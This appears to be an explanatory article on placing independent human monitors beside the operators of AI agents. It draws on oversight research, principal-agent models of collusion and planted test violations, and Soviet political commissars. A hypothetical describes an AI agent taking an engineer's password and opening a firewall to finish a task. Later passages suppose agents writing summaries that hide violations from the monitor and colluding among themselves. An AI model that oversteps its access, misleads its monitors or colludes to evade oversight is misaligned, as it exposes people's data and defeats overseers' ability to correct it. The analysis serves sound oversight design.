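# Independent human monitors beside the operators of capable AI systems

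## What does it mean to place a monitor beside the operator of an AI system?

In independent human monitoring of an AI system, an organisation puts a second person, the monitor, next to the person who runs the system. The monitor gives the system no instructions, but rates the work and reports on it to somebody outside the chain of command. Armies, banks and regulators used versions of this arrangement long before AI. It has become relevant to AI because companies now give long tasks to AI agents, often with nobody watching each step. These agents are programs built on language models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a command line.

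At a hypothetical software company that maintains a billing system for hospitals, 400 AI agents write, test and release the code. One employee, the operator, sets their tasks, decides which files and servers each agent may access, and restarts agents that get stuck. The agents finish about 10,000 code changes a week, and the operator's bonus grows with the number of changes. A human monitor works on the same floor and reads the logs, which record what each agent did and what the operator told it to do. He grades the week's work every Friday, and a poor grade cuts the operator's bonus. He also reports to the company's board once a month. He cannot give agents tasks or take tasks away from them.

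The board is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf the AI system runs and to whom the monitor reports. Elsewhere the principal could be a regulator or the public. The *operator* is the person or team that directs the AI system and answers for its output. The *monitor* is a human who works beside the operator and watches both the operator and the AI system, without directing the work. The operator has *command power*, the authority to decide what the AI system does. The monitor has *evaluation power*, the authority to rate performance or report on it, with consequences for those he rates. If the Friday grade had no effect on the bonus or on anything else, he would have no evaluation power, however candid his grades were. *Stop power* is the authority to halt or block an action, a release or a training run (the process that produces or alters a model). In this company, the operator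 and her superiors have it. An organisation could also give it to the monitor, but people disagree about whether it should.

A *reporting line* is the chain of people who instruct someone, rate their work, pay them and can dismiss them. The operator's line runs to the head of engineering and then to the chief executive. The monitor's line runs to a committee of the board. A workplace has a *dual hierarchy* when two chains of authority meet there, one for command and one for oversight. Different people can hold different powers within a reporting line. If the board instructs the monitor but the head of engineering approves his pay rise, part of his line runs through the people he rates, even if the organisation chart suggests otherwise. The same problem can arise for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems.

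Writing on company boards also separates command from evaluation. Drawing on that literature, Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. Stop power therefore counts as control. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some act of control. Without control, it can find failures afterwards, help to correct some of them, and give managers a reason to avoid the next one. The monitor in the software company works mainly through that last effect, because the operator knows while working that somebody will read the day's logs.

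### Four arrangements that resemble it

The most familiar safeguard is an operator who checks the AI's output herself, usually called a *human in the loop*. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the role causally. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without her contribution, which makes her a gate. She is *on* the loop if the process runs by default without her but she can prevent, change or override the result, which makes her a switch. For example, an operator is a gate if no code change goes live until she clicks a button, and a switch if each change goes live after ten minutes unless she objects.

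Either way, the board learns about the operator only what she chooses to tell it. She is part of the process she checks, and her bonus rises with every change she lets through. Baum and Laux accept that a person can oversee a process she runs, but they warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The gate in the invented case is also doubtful because 10,000 changes in a forty-hour week leave the operator about fourteen seconds for each. Manheim and Homewood describe the likely result, in which a person approves what a computer has already decided and so gives an automated process the mere appearance of human oversight.

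The operator's own superior can watch her and has stronger means of correcting her than the monitor does, but he is not independent of the output. The head of engineering answers to the chief executive for the same 10,000 changes, so any fault he reports upwards is a fault in his own department. He also learns much of what he knows from the operator. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output can undermine oversight, and the head of engineering may well have set those targets himself. He therefore has reasons not to report everything, though a conscientious superior may still do so.

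An outside auditor who comes once a year has that distance but is absent for most of the work. Between two visits the agents make about half a million changes, and the company knows when the auditor is coming. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes current outside assessments of leading AI developers as one-off snapshots that stay valid for an unknown length of time. Most of the assessors have no more access than the public, and they depend on the company's goodwill. The paper proposes continuous monitoring, with access comparable to that of a trusted internal engineer, which would bring the auditor close to the monitor's position. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) says that audits and design reviews matter, but that human oversight in the narrower sense takes place while the system is operating. However, the monitor shares a floor with the operator all year, which leaves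 far more time than yearly visits do for *capture*, in which a monitor gradually adopts the interests or outlook of those he monitors.

A second AI system could watch the first, and could go through every log, which no person can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why somebody needs to look at long runs as a whole. OpenAI reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. It paused access, then added monitoring of whole trajectories (the full sequence of steps a model takes on a task) before restoring access in limited form.

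Software of this kind watches the agent, but not the operator unless somebody sets it up to do so. In the software company, the operator's own team would probably configure it and receive its alerts. The board also cannot hold the software accountable for failing to give a warning, and Manheim and Homewood note that oversight for legal or governance purposes sometimes requires an accountable human. Gaube and colleagues list technology as an optional part of the oversight task, in support of the people who carry it out, which seems a better role for a second AI here. The human monitor could use it to choose which logs to read, as long as the operator cannot adjust it.

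### The monitor watches the operator as well as the AI

Recent papers on oversight personnel separate the person who uses an AI system from the person who oversees its use. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who uses a mental-health chatbot while oversight personnel follow the conversation from outside and look for dangerous situations, such as talk of suicide. Gaube and colleagues build a framework on the same distinction. Their *task layer* contains the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them, and their *oversight layer* contains the people who monitor all of this and intervene. In their hospital example, a radiologist reads brain scans with the help of an AI tool, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer checks whether the tool's performance drifts.

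In these terms, the operator belongs to the task layer, so the monitor oversees her too. Baum and Laux explicitly include the human who works with the AI system among the things an overseer may correct, along with the system itself, that human's tools, the surrounding organisation, and the result.

None of this yet amounts to independence. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles, and the same radiologist can fill both by reading a scan and overruling the tool. Ditz and colleagues draw a diagram in which oversight personnel report to and take instructions from a "superior", such as the organisation's management. The diagram does not show whether that superior also commands the user, which in the software company determines whether there is a dual hierarchy. Baum and Laux come closest to the design. Where the person on the front line unavoidably both runs and oversees the process,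 they propose a structurally independent overseer at another level, who reviews patterns over time or compliance with rules.

A monitor watches both the AI system and its operator, and either can fail without the other. Suppose the operator tells an agent to repair a slow test, and the repair requires a software package that the company's firewall blocks. The agent retrieves an engineer's password from an old settings file, changes the firewall rule, downloads the package and finishes the repair. The change leaves hospital billing records exposed to the internet for six hours. The agent has exceeded its instructions, and the operator may have had no part in it.

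On Wednesday she notices, restores the rule and changes the password. An incident report would halt the agents for several days and cost her most of the month's bonus, so she relabels the run as a failed test, leaves it out of the weekly summary and tells nobody. Even if the agents behave as they should from then on, the operator's failure remains, and no test of the AI system would reveal it. Manheim and Homewood see the same incentive in whole firms, which have reasons to hide failures or at least not to look hard for them.

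The use of the password appears in the agent's log, but the relabelling appears only in a record of the operator's actions. A monitor who receives only agent logs can therefore catch Tuesday's failure and miss Wednesday's. He also has to work out who did what, because an operator could blame an agent for a deletion she made herself, or an agent's deletion could make an honest operator look dishonest. The operator is his best witness, but he is there to monitor her as well as the agents. His report to the board needs to treat the agents and the operator separately, because a single grade for the week's work would make it harder to tell their conduct apart.

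### Four conditions, and which of them independence serves

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four conditions that a person must meet to be an effective overseer.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer does not meet this condition, and neither does somebody whose stop button does not work.
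- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that attention drifts.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due weight for other interests.

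For Sterz and colleagues, four conditions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much of it is enough depends on the setting. The argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that for some features of a job, only considerable empirical research could show which condition they help or harm. They also wrote about overseeing the AI system, so applying the conditions to a monitor who watches the operator extends their account.

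Independence most directly supports fitting intentions, a condition with little equivalent in the text of the EU AI Act. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the hiring software. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker, the two duties conflict. The operator in the software company faces a similar conflict whenever caution reduces her output. Giving the evaluation to someone with no share in the bonus spares the evaluator that conflict, but it does not make him diligent. Ditz and colleagues point out that poor working conditions can erode motivation and attention in oversight personnel, and an independent monitor is just as susceptible to this.

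Ditz and colleagues observe that a threat from another person undermines an overseer's self-control, because somebody else then steers what the overseer does. If the head of engineering can dismiss the monitor, that threat may influence the monitor even if he never mentions it. A separate reporting line takes the power of dismissal from the people under evaluation and gives it to the board, which matters if the board would rather not hear bad news.

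Placing a monitor beside the operator has a mixed effect on epistemic access. Baum and Laux note that taking part in a process brings engagement and familiarity but somewhat reduces critical distance. The monitor has that distance but is less familiar with the work, so he may not know why a task was urgent or which odd-looking command is routine. He can learn some of this by sitting on the same floor as the operator.

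The monitor also needs some independence from the AI system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's point that sound assessment requires judgment at least partly independent of the system being assessed. Their example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, thinks about danger to patients in terms of the system's models, even when overruling it. A monitor who reads only the agents' summaries of their own work risks something similar. One possible countermeasure, mentioned by Sterz and colleagues, is to form a view of the case before seeing the system's output.

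A monitor's time is also limited. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI model had graded, or about fifteen seconds for each answer. Participants often checked every test in turn, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that concentrated on borderline cases or on the model's known weaknesses. These were design workshops and did not measure how many errors people catch. A monitor with 10,000 changes to check a week also has about fifteen seconds for each, so he will have to sample them, and his independence does not help him choose the right sample.

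The design gives up the most in causal power. The monitor cannot close the gap in the firewall. He can lower a grade and write a report, but both take effect only through other people. Baum and Laux class the periodic review of logs as *asynchronous* oversight, which changes how a process behaves in future but not the decisions already made. Reading the logs on Friday is too late to protect records that were exposed on Tuesday. Whether this delay is tolerable depends on how much damage an agent can do between readings. If the board ignored his reports altogether, the monitor would be close to the mere observer whom Sterz and colleagues rule out.

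The design can therefore fail in three ways. First, the monitor may not report a problem because he is afraid, captured, or in *collusion* with the operator, meaning that he has agreed, openly or tacitly, to hide what the operator wants hidden. Second, he may miss a problem because the logs are incomplete or too long, or because the work is too difficult for him to follow. Third, he may report accurately, but the board, which also profits from the 10,000 changes, may not act on his report. Gaube and colleagues warn that ineffective oversight can create an illusion of control, and that the overseer may then be blamed for a failure instead of the organisation that did not give him the means to prevent it.

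## Why separate the monitor from the operator, and when will the two collude?

The software company could save the monitor's salary by asking the operator to be careful as well as fast. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why that request tends to fail. They study a worker with several duties, only some of which her employer can measure. Their first example is schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents of such schemes would prefer a fixed wage because they expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the test accurately measures what it covers and teachers respond strongly to money. The more strongly teachers respond, the less attention they give to whatever the test leaves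 out.

In the main version of the model, the worker finds effort equally burdensome whichever duty she spends it on, so attention to one duty leaves less for the others. Suppose the operator earns a $10 bonus for every 100 code changes. Her agents finish about 250 changes an hour, so an hour spent on output earns her about $25, while an hour spent checking which servers the agents can reach earns her no bonus. If the board doubles the bonus, she gives up about $50 for each hour she spends checking.

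The board could also pay her for caution, but it would need a way to measure it, and a month without incidents may only mean that she was lucky. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer has to pay a worker an extra ½rα²σ² to make up for the uncertainty this noise adds to her income, where α is the reward per unit of measured performance, σ² is the variance of the measurement error and r is her aversion to risk. If the measure is very noisy, any substantial reward for caution is expensive. The board could instead shrink the output bonus until caution no longer costs her much, but then it would probably get fewer code changes.

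The software company could also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers, even identical ones, should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards. They also find that the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task, because he would have to compensate two people for the risk in one measurement. For the software company, this suggests leaving the output bonus with the operator and paying the monitor an amount that doesn't depend on output. It also counts against giving the monitor a small share of the bonus to keep him "constructive".

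However, the result depends on whether the duties can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to separate them, since a worker paid by the piece may always be able to trade care for speed. Much of the operator's caution is likewise hard to separate from her other work. The monitor can check afterwards which servers an agent could reach, but only the operator can refuse the access beforehand. Hiring a monitor therefore leaves the operator tempted to trade care for speed.

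The monitor adds a measurement of the operator's care. In the model, rewarding one activity becomes less attractive when competing activities are harder to measure. The board can reward both care and output if the Friday grade tracks her care reasonably well, but if the grade is mostly noise, the company would do better to cut her output bonus, even with a monitor.

Separation can also make people search harder for evidence, as Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in "Advocates" (1999). Suppose the board has to decide whether its agents may work on live hospital records. It will allow full access if it sees only evidence of large benefits, no access if it sees only evidence of danger, and a small trial if it sees both or neither. The board cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can reward people only according to the decision it reaches.

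If a single investigator looks for both benefits and dangers and finds evidence of both, the board makes the same decision it would have made without him. Once he has found evidence of benefits, looking for dangers can only undo his result. Two people assigned to argue opposite sides do not have this problem, because each can move the decision towards their own side whatever the other finds.

The drawback of using opposing advocates is that each has a reason to hide whatever helps the other side. The operator already has a reason to argue for more access, so a monitor who looks for dangers would tell the board what it isn't hearing from her. But the same monitor also grades the operator every Friday, and someone paid to argue against her is poorly placed to grade her fairly. The case for advocacy therefore seems stronger for occasional decisions about access or release than for routine evaluation.

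### How a side deal pays

All of this assumes that the monitor reports what he finds. Tirole drops that assumption in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper he published in revised form the following year. He describes an organisation with a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent at the bottom. Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf. In the software company, the agent corresponds to the operator and the supervisor to the monitor.

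The agent chooses how hard to work, and the principal cannot see that choice. Everybody sees the outcome, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The supervisor also sees some information about the agent's effort and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that the pieces arrived. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample and reports the number. He can forge the evidence to make the number look lower.

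If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the engineer's ability to forge does no harm. The principal pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. The principal also pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. The principal then knows as much as if he had inspected the pieces himself, at the cost of the engineer's salary.

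Tirole then allows *hidden transfers*, which are payments or favours between worker and engineer that the principal cannot observe. Each reported fault costs the worker money, and the engineer loses nothing by omitting it, so both are better off if the worker gives the engineer even a small favour to report fewer faults. Changing the engineer's pay does not help, because the two can choose whichever report earns them the most in total and split the money. Tirole concludes that the engineer is useless in this example and that the principal would not hire him.

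That result is extreme because the principal learns about quality only from the engineer. Tirole notes that if the principal later observes something related to quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives the engineer a reason to press the worker. The board of the software company might use complaints from hospitals in this way, although many security failures never come to light. Without such a check, the board keeps the right to decide but depends on its subordinates for everything it knows. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

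As evidence that such coalitions exist, Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their employees, and that it was very hard to learn from them what went on in their workshops. Tirole chose these case studies because they fit his theory, so they show that coalitions occur but not how often. They also suggest that collusion doesn't require cash payments, and Tirole expects most hidden transfers to take some form other than money.

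He also argues that long relationships help people to enforce such deals, because a favour done one month can be returned the next. He sees this as one reason organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants from post to post. By this argument, a monitor who sits on the operator's floor all year could collude with the operator more easily.

### What a truthful report costs

In the published version of his model, and in later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont, Tirole limited what the supervisor can do. The supervisor may find proof of a problem or find nothing. If he finds proof he can hide it, but he cannot invent proof that does not exist. An entry in a tamper-proof log is evidence of this kind. The principal can then prevent collusion by paying enough for the proof:

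reward for reporting ≥ *k* × the operator's stake in silence

The stake is what the operator loses if the monitor reports. The factor *k*, between 0 and 1, is the value of a bribe or favour to the monitor as a share of what the operator gives up to provide it. Money given in secret loses some of its value because both sides have to conceal it, and a favour may be worth less to the monitor than what the operator gives up.

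Suppose a report about Wednesday's cover-up would cost the operator 100, so she would give up anything less than that to prevent it. If *k* is 0.5, a favour that costs her 100 is worth 50 to the monitor, so the board must pay him at least 50 for the report. If the board paid him 40, she could offer him a favour that costs her 90 and is worth 45 to him. He would gain 5 by staying silent, and she would gain 10. A monitor on a fixed salary earns nothing extra for reporting, so he has a financial reason to take almost any offer.

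Under this condition, a higher penalty for the operator also means the monitor needs a higher reward. If the board doubles her penalty to 200 to deter her, the reward he needs rises to 100. A board that raises the penalty but not the reward may receive fewer reports than before, and could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

It may be cheaper to lower *k*. At a stake of 100, cutting *k* from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the necessary reward from 50 to 20. The board might, for example, bar the monitor from later taking a job in the operator's department, or keep the operator's managers out of decisions about the monitor's pay. Field experiments that changed who chose and paid auditors were, in these terms, partly attempts to lower *k*. Fear of exposure also reduces the necessary reward. If a colluding monitor has a 10% chance of being discovered and would then lose 200, he expects to lose 20 by colluding,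 so a reward of 30 is enough instead of 50.

In practice nobody can look up the value of *k*, and it may change when other things do. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort) derives the cost of making a side deal instead of assuming it. In its model, the cost depends on the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervisor's information, among other things. The condition is therefore more useful for showing whether a change makes the monitor more or less likely to collude than for setting his salary.

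It also leaves out threats. The operator might make the monitor's working life miserable if he reports, so the monitor's reward would have to outweigh that as well. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses a principal who relies on a monitor's messages when the person under suspicion can retaliate. If the monitor were certain to tell the truth, the principal should respond strongly to each message. But if a report always leads to an investigation, the operator can infer from the investigation that the monitor reported, and can threaten to punish him for it. The board could weaken that inference by sometimes investigating when the monitor has reported nothing. It may then have to leave some true reports without an immediate response, which is a real drawback when an agent has just opened a firewall.

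### Paying the monitor to look

A monitor can collude with an operator by agreeing not to read the logs, which leaves him with no findings to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this kind of deal from a later one to misreport what the supervisor found. They find that the principal can ignore the earlier kind if supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. Reading the logs of 400 agents might not be cheap and might turn up nothing. The monitor might also stop reading without any deal, because the work is tedious.

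Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract for this problem that works even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title introduces the problem with a restaurant example. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, but she is too busy to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he will make that report without counting. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

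Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had earlier proposed making the monitor the owner. Rahman objects that an owner who has to pay for good work himself has a reason to deny that it was good.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

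The formal version has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. With probability *μ* the owner asks Friday to work, and otherwise she secretly asks him to shirk. Robinson receives 1/*μ* for correctly reporting work and 1/(1−*μ*) for correctly reporting shirking. With *μ* at 0.9, these payments are about 1.11 and 10. On average, Robinson earns 2 minus an effort cost of 1 if he looks, and 1 if he guesses, whichever answer he gives. He is therefore just willing to look, and a slightly larger payment would make looking the better choice.

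Organisations already do much the same. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets with marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

The software company could plant violations in its agents' logs. Suppose that checking one case, such as a day's work by one group of agents, costs the monitor 4 in time and effort. The board plants a violation in 10% of cases, and a monitor who looks finds 80% of them. Each case he checks then has an 8% chance of earning the reward *R*, and checking pays only if

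0.10 × 0.80 × *R* ≥ 4, so *R* ≥ 50.

The reward must be larger when violations are planted less often. If the board plants violations in only 1% of cases, the reward has to be at least 500. Under Rahman's result, the owner can make tests as rare as she likes only if there is no limit on what she can pay. A company with an ordinary salary budget therefore has to test fairly often.

The reward of 50 matches the earlier figure for preventing a side deal only because of the numbers chosen. The monitor must not be able to tell a planted violation from a real one, so the board has to offer the same reward for both, and that reward has to meet the stricter condition. If the operator's stake rises to 200, preventing a side deal takes a reward of 100, even though 50 would still be enough to make the monitor look.

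The plants also make it harder for the monitor to hide things. A diligent monitor misses one plant in five, so one missing report is weak evidence that he is hiding something. If the misses are independent, he would miss three plants in a row less than 1% of the time, so the board has good reason to ask questions when that happens.

### Why false alarms must cost something

A reward for finds would fail on its own, because the monitor could flag every case as suspicious without opening a log, and the board would learn nothing from the flags. He would collect 50 in the 10% of cases with a plant, an average of 5 per case for no effort, while honest checking would leave him with 0.08 × 50 − 4 = 0.

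Suppose each false alarm costs the monitor *F*, and ignore real violations. Flagging everything then earns him an average of 5 − 0.9*F* per case, so he loses money by doing it once *F* exceeds about 5.6. Rahman's contract deals with the same problem by paying the monitor for correctly reporting that no violation occurred and withholding payment for a wrong answer.

The charge should not be much higher than necessary. Suppose the monitor has read the logs and remains unsure about one case. With a reward of 50 and a charge of 5.6, he gains on average by reporting if he thinks the chance of a violation is above about 10%. If the board raises the charge to 50, that threshold rises to 50%, so he will keep quiet about a case he thinks has a 40% chance of being a serious breach, even though most boards would want to hear about it.

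Real violations complicate the calculation further, because an alarm in a case without a planted violation may be correct. The board therefore has to investigate before it can call the alarm false. If the operator's department investigates, the operator gains influence over the monitor's pay.

Rahman concedes that collusion can defeat his contracts. Friday knows whether the owner asked him to shirk and can simply tell Robinson, who then gives the right answer without looking. The software company's board faces the same problem when it tests whether the monitor notices misconduct by the operator. It might ask her to mislabel a run, but she would then know about the test and could warn him. The board can plant a violation by an AI agent without telling her, and this might catch her as well if she finds the violation first and covers it up. Tests of the operator's own conduct are harder to keep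 secret, and a monitor who passes every test on the agents may still be protecting her.

Somebody also has to check that whoever plants the violations keeps them secret. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) considers a chain in which each guardian monitors the one before. If guardians have no ethical motives and any two neighbours can bargain away a punishment, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded, and adding another guardian does not help. Real organisations employ at least some people who report misconduct even when doing so harms them, so the result is better read as a warning against relying on money alone. It also gives the board a practical reason to consider a monitor's character when hiring.

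### When the monitor is watching an AI system

These models concern people, whom an employer can pay, fine and dismiss, so they cover the operator but not her AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives work on human workers through their self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might manage to build in something like self-interest, but this could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm because they cannot do a task properly, which a bonus would not fix.

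The monitor's grade therefore affects the operator directly but affects the AI system only if somebody acts on it. The company could withdraw an agent's access or replace the underlying model. A developer could also use the grades in training, but training would then favour whatever earns good grades, which might include conduct that only looks clean in the logs. This would be the same problem as with the teachers and the test, because monitors can reward only what they can see.

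An AI system may be able to persuade the monitor that a breach was harmless, even though it has no money to offer him. It can also save him work, which may be the more common danger. The monitor in the earlier example needs 4 units of effort to check a case and finds 80% of the plants. If the agents also write a summary of each case, he might spend only 0.5 units reading it and find 30% of the plants. With a reward of 50, the summary earns him 0.03 × 50 − 0.5 = 1 per case on average, while the full logs earn him nothing after effort. The reward that was just enough to make him read the logs now leads him to read the summaries, without any bribe or threat. The board would have to raise it to 70 to make reading the logs equally worthwhile.

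If the agents under review write the summaries, they also influence which 30% the monitor finds. Tirole assumed that the supervisor makes his own observations and might then misreport them. A monitor of AI agents gets much of his evidence from the system he is watching, so he may pass on a false account in good faith. The reward for reporting cannot correct this, because he has already reported what he knows. The board would need records that neither the operator nor the agents can alter, and it should place some of its planted violations where an agent's summary is likely to omit them.

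In Tirole's model, the operator needs the supervisor's silence. But if she can instruct her AI agents to leave an episode out of their reports, she doesn't need the monitor's silence, and the board could pay him generously for reports while she bypasses him. Kolt notes that AI agents may create further agents to help with a task, and that these may collude among themselves. So the monitor has to consider possible collusion between the operator and the system, or among the agents, as well as any offer she makes to him.

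### The dispute over agency theory and AI

Researchers disagree about how far this body of economics applies to AI. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used it to criticize a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies for what people want and some of them come to seek influence. Hanson read the scenario as a claim about *agency rents*, the extra income that agents can extract because their principals cannot observe them perfectly. He saw nothing in the economic literature to suggest that more capable agents would extract so much that their principals would be better off without them.

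Christiano replied that his argument does not depend on unusually large rents. Ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively richer and more influential, and the serious harm might come later, for example in a conflict between them and humans. Models of agency measure how much an agent can extract while doing a job, not what it does with the proceeds afterwards, so Hanson and Christiano were partly arguing about different quantities.

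Most principal-agent models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They therefore leave out cases like an agent opening a firewall with an old password when nobody had thought of that possibility. Few models have an agent more capable than the principal, and most assume that courts will enforce the contract. Small changes in the assumptions also change the results a good deal. The absence of catastrophes from this literature is therefore weak evidence that AI agents are safe.

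People who see more promise in the theory answer that economists could extend it to principals who are less capable than their agents, as a few papers have already done. Competition could also limit what an AI agent extracts, because a developer can copy a good system far more easily than an employer can train another skilled worker. But rents tend to grow as tasks become more complex and harder to observe, and companies are moving AI agents toward such tasks.

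Kolt takes a position between the two camps. He finds agency theory and agency law useful for identifying problems with AI agents, such as unequal information between agent and principal, the limits of the agent's authority, its loyalty, and its power to delegate. He is much less confident in the usual remedies. Incentives may not influence an AI agent, and human monitoring is expensive when the agent works at superhuman speed and scale. Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but they are susceptible to the same failures. Like Manheim and Homewood, he also says that monitoring alone cannot prevent failures.

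The theory seems most reliable for the two people in the software company's arrangement, the operator and the monitor. They have salaries, careers and reasons to keep on good terms, and Tirole's and Rahman's arguments apply to them much as they would in a factory. The theory is less useful for the AI agents, which have no salary or career to protect.

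## What happened when armies placed political officers beside commanders?

A revolutionary government that takes over an army usually inherits officers trained under the old regime. It cannot train replacements before the next battle, and an officer who changes sides may take his soldiers and guns with him. Several governments therefore placed political officers beside commanders. The government or ruling party was the principal, the commander was the operator and the political officer was the monitor, although this monitor had powers that the one in the software company lacks.

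An early example comes from revolutionary France. In April 1793 General Dumouriez, who commanded its army in the north, deserted to the Austrians. That month the National Convention, the elected assembly, attached some of its members to the armies as *representatives on mission*. They watched the generals and reported to the Convention, but they could also suspend or arrest a general, and many took part in supply and operations. Meanwhile, revolutionary courts sent several unsuccessful generals to the guillotine, so commanders had reason to fear that a defeat would be treated as treason. It is therefore hard to tell what watching the generals achieved by itself, and the same is true of the later cases.

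### The commissar of 1918

The Bolsheviks faced the same problem when they built the Red Army. Most unit commanders in the civil war had been tsarist officers, according to *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981), a US Army study. The revolutionaries themselves lacked military skills, as Leon Trotsky, who led the army, admitted in a 1923 order, *The Red Army on a Peace Footing*.

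*Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918), a decree of 6 April, left military decisions to the commander, who alone answered for the result of the battle, and put a *commissar* at his side. The commissar read the same reports and dispatches as the commander, was present at all his work and countersigned his orders. By signing, he vouched for the motive behind an order, not its quality. If he thought a plan was merely bad, he had to let it go ahead and report his dissatisfaction to the superior Military Council. He could countermand an order only if he had grounds to believe the commander's motives were counter-revolutionary.

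On paper, the commissar could object to an order he thought incompetent but could block only one he thought disloyal. This distinction is hard to apply. Suppose a former tsarist colonel orders his regiment to give up a bridge. The order could be a sensible retreat, a blunder or a deliberate betrayal. To tell which, the commissar has to work out what a loyal and competent officer would have done, though he may never have commanded troops himself. If he signs the order, he must then make sure that the regiment obeys it to the letter, and his signature will still be on it if the colonel turns out to be a traitor.

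Commissars had more protection than most monitors get. Interfering with their work was an extremely serious crime. A central bureau coordinated them, issued their instructions and answered their requests, so they did not depend on commanders for these. Later, as the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes, the Bolsheviks founded a Political Administration to supervise the commissars, which gave the army a full dual hierarchy.

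According to the same encyclopedia, the Bolsheviks also meant the commissar to strengthen the commander's authority over his troops. Soldiers who distrusted a tsarist officer had a reason to obey his orders if a commissar had signed them. An operator with nothing to hide may welcome a monitor for similar reasons.

### Five changes in seventeen years

Trotsky expected the arrangement to end. In a 1919 text hosted by the Marxists Internet Archive, he wrote that thousands of commissars had gained military experience and were taking command of units. He looked forward to each unit having a single person responsible for its military, political and moral matters.

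His successor, Mikhail Frunze, began the change to *one-man command* in 1925. Connolly reports that by then more than three quarters of corps commanders were party members, as were almost half of the commanders at lower levels. Frunze stopped having political officers countersign every order, but only unit by unit, as each commander came to seem politically reliable. The political officer became an assistant who countersigned only orders on party matters. Connolly writes that the change was complete in 1931, while other historians say 1934.

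The Party therefore reduced political officers' powers as it came to trust commanders more, which seems sensible. But party membership was a less reliable measure of trust than it looked, because once it helped an officer get full command of his unit, ambitious officers had a reason to join regardless of their beliefs.

Dual command returned in May 1937. Bruz (2025), in *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians*, compares historians' explanations for this. Western historians mostly point to Stalin's distrust of his officers, and several see the decision as the first step towards the army purge. Soviet historians usually repeated the official reasons, such as the army's new equipment and the soldiers' rising cultural and political needs. Bruz adds that Stalin had told the party leadership a few months earlier that class struggle would sharpen as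 socialism advanced. On that premise, it was logical to watch the army more closely.

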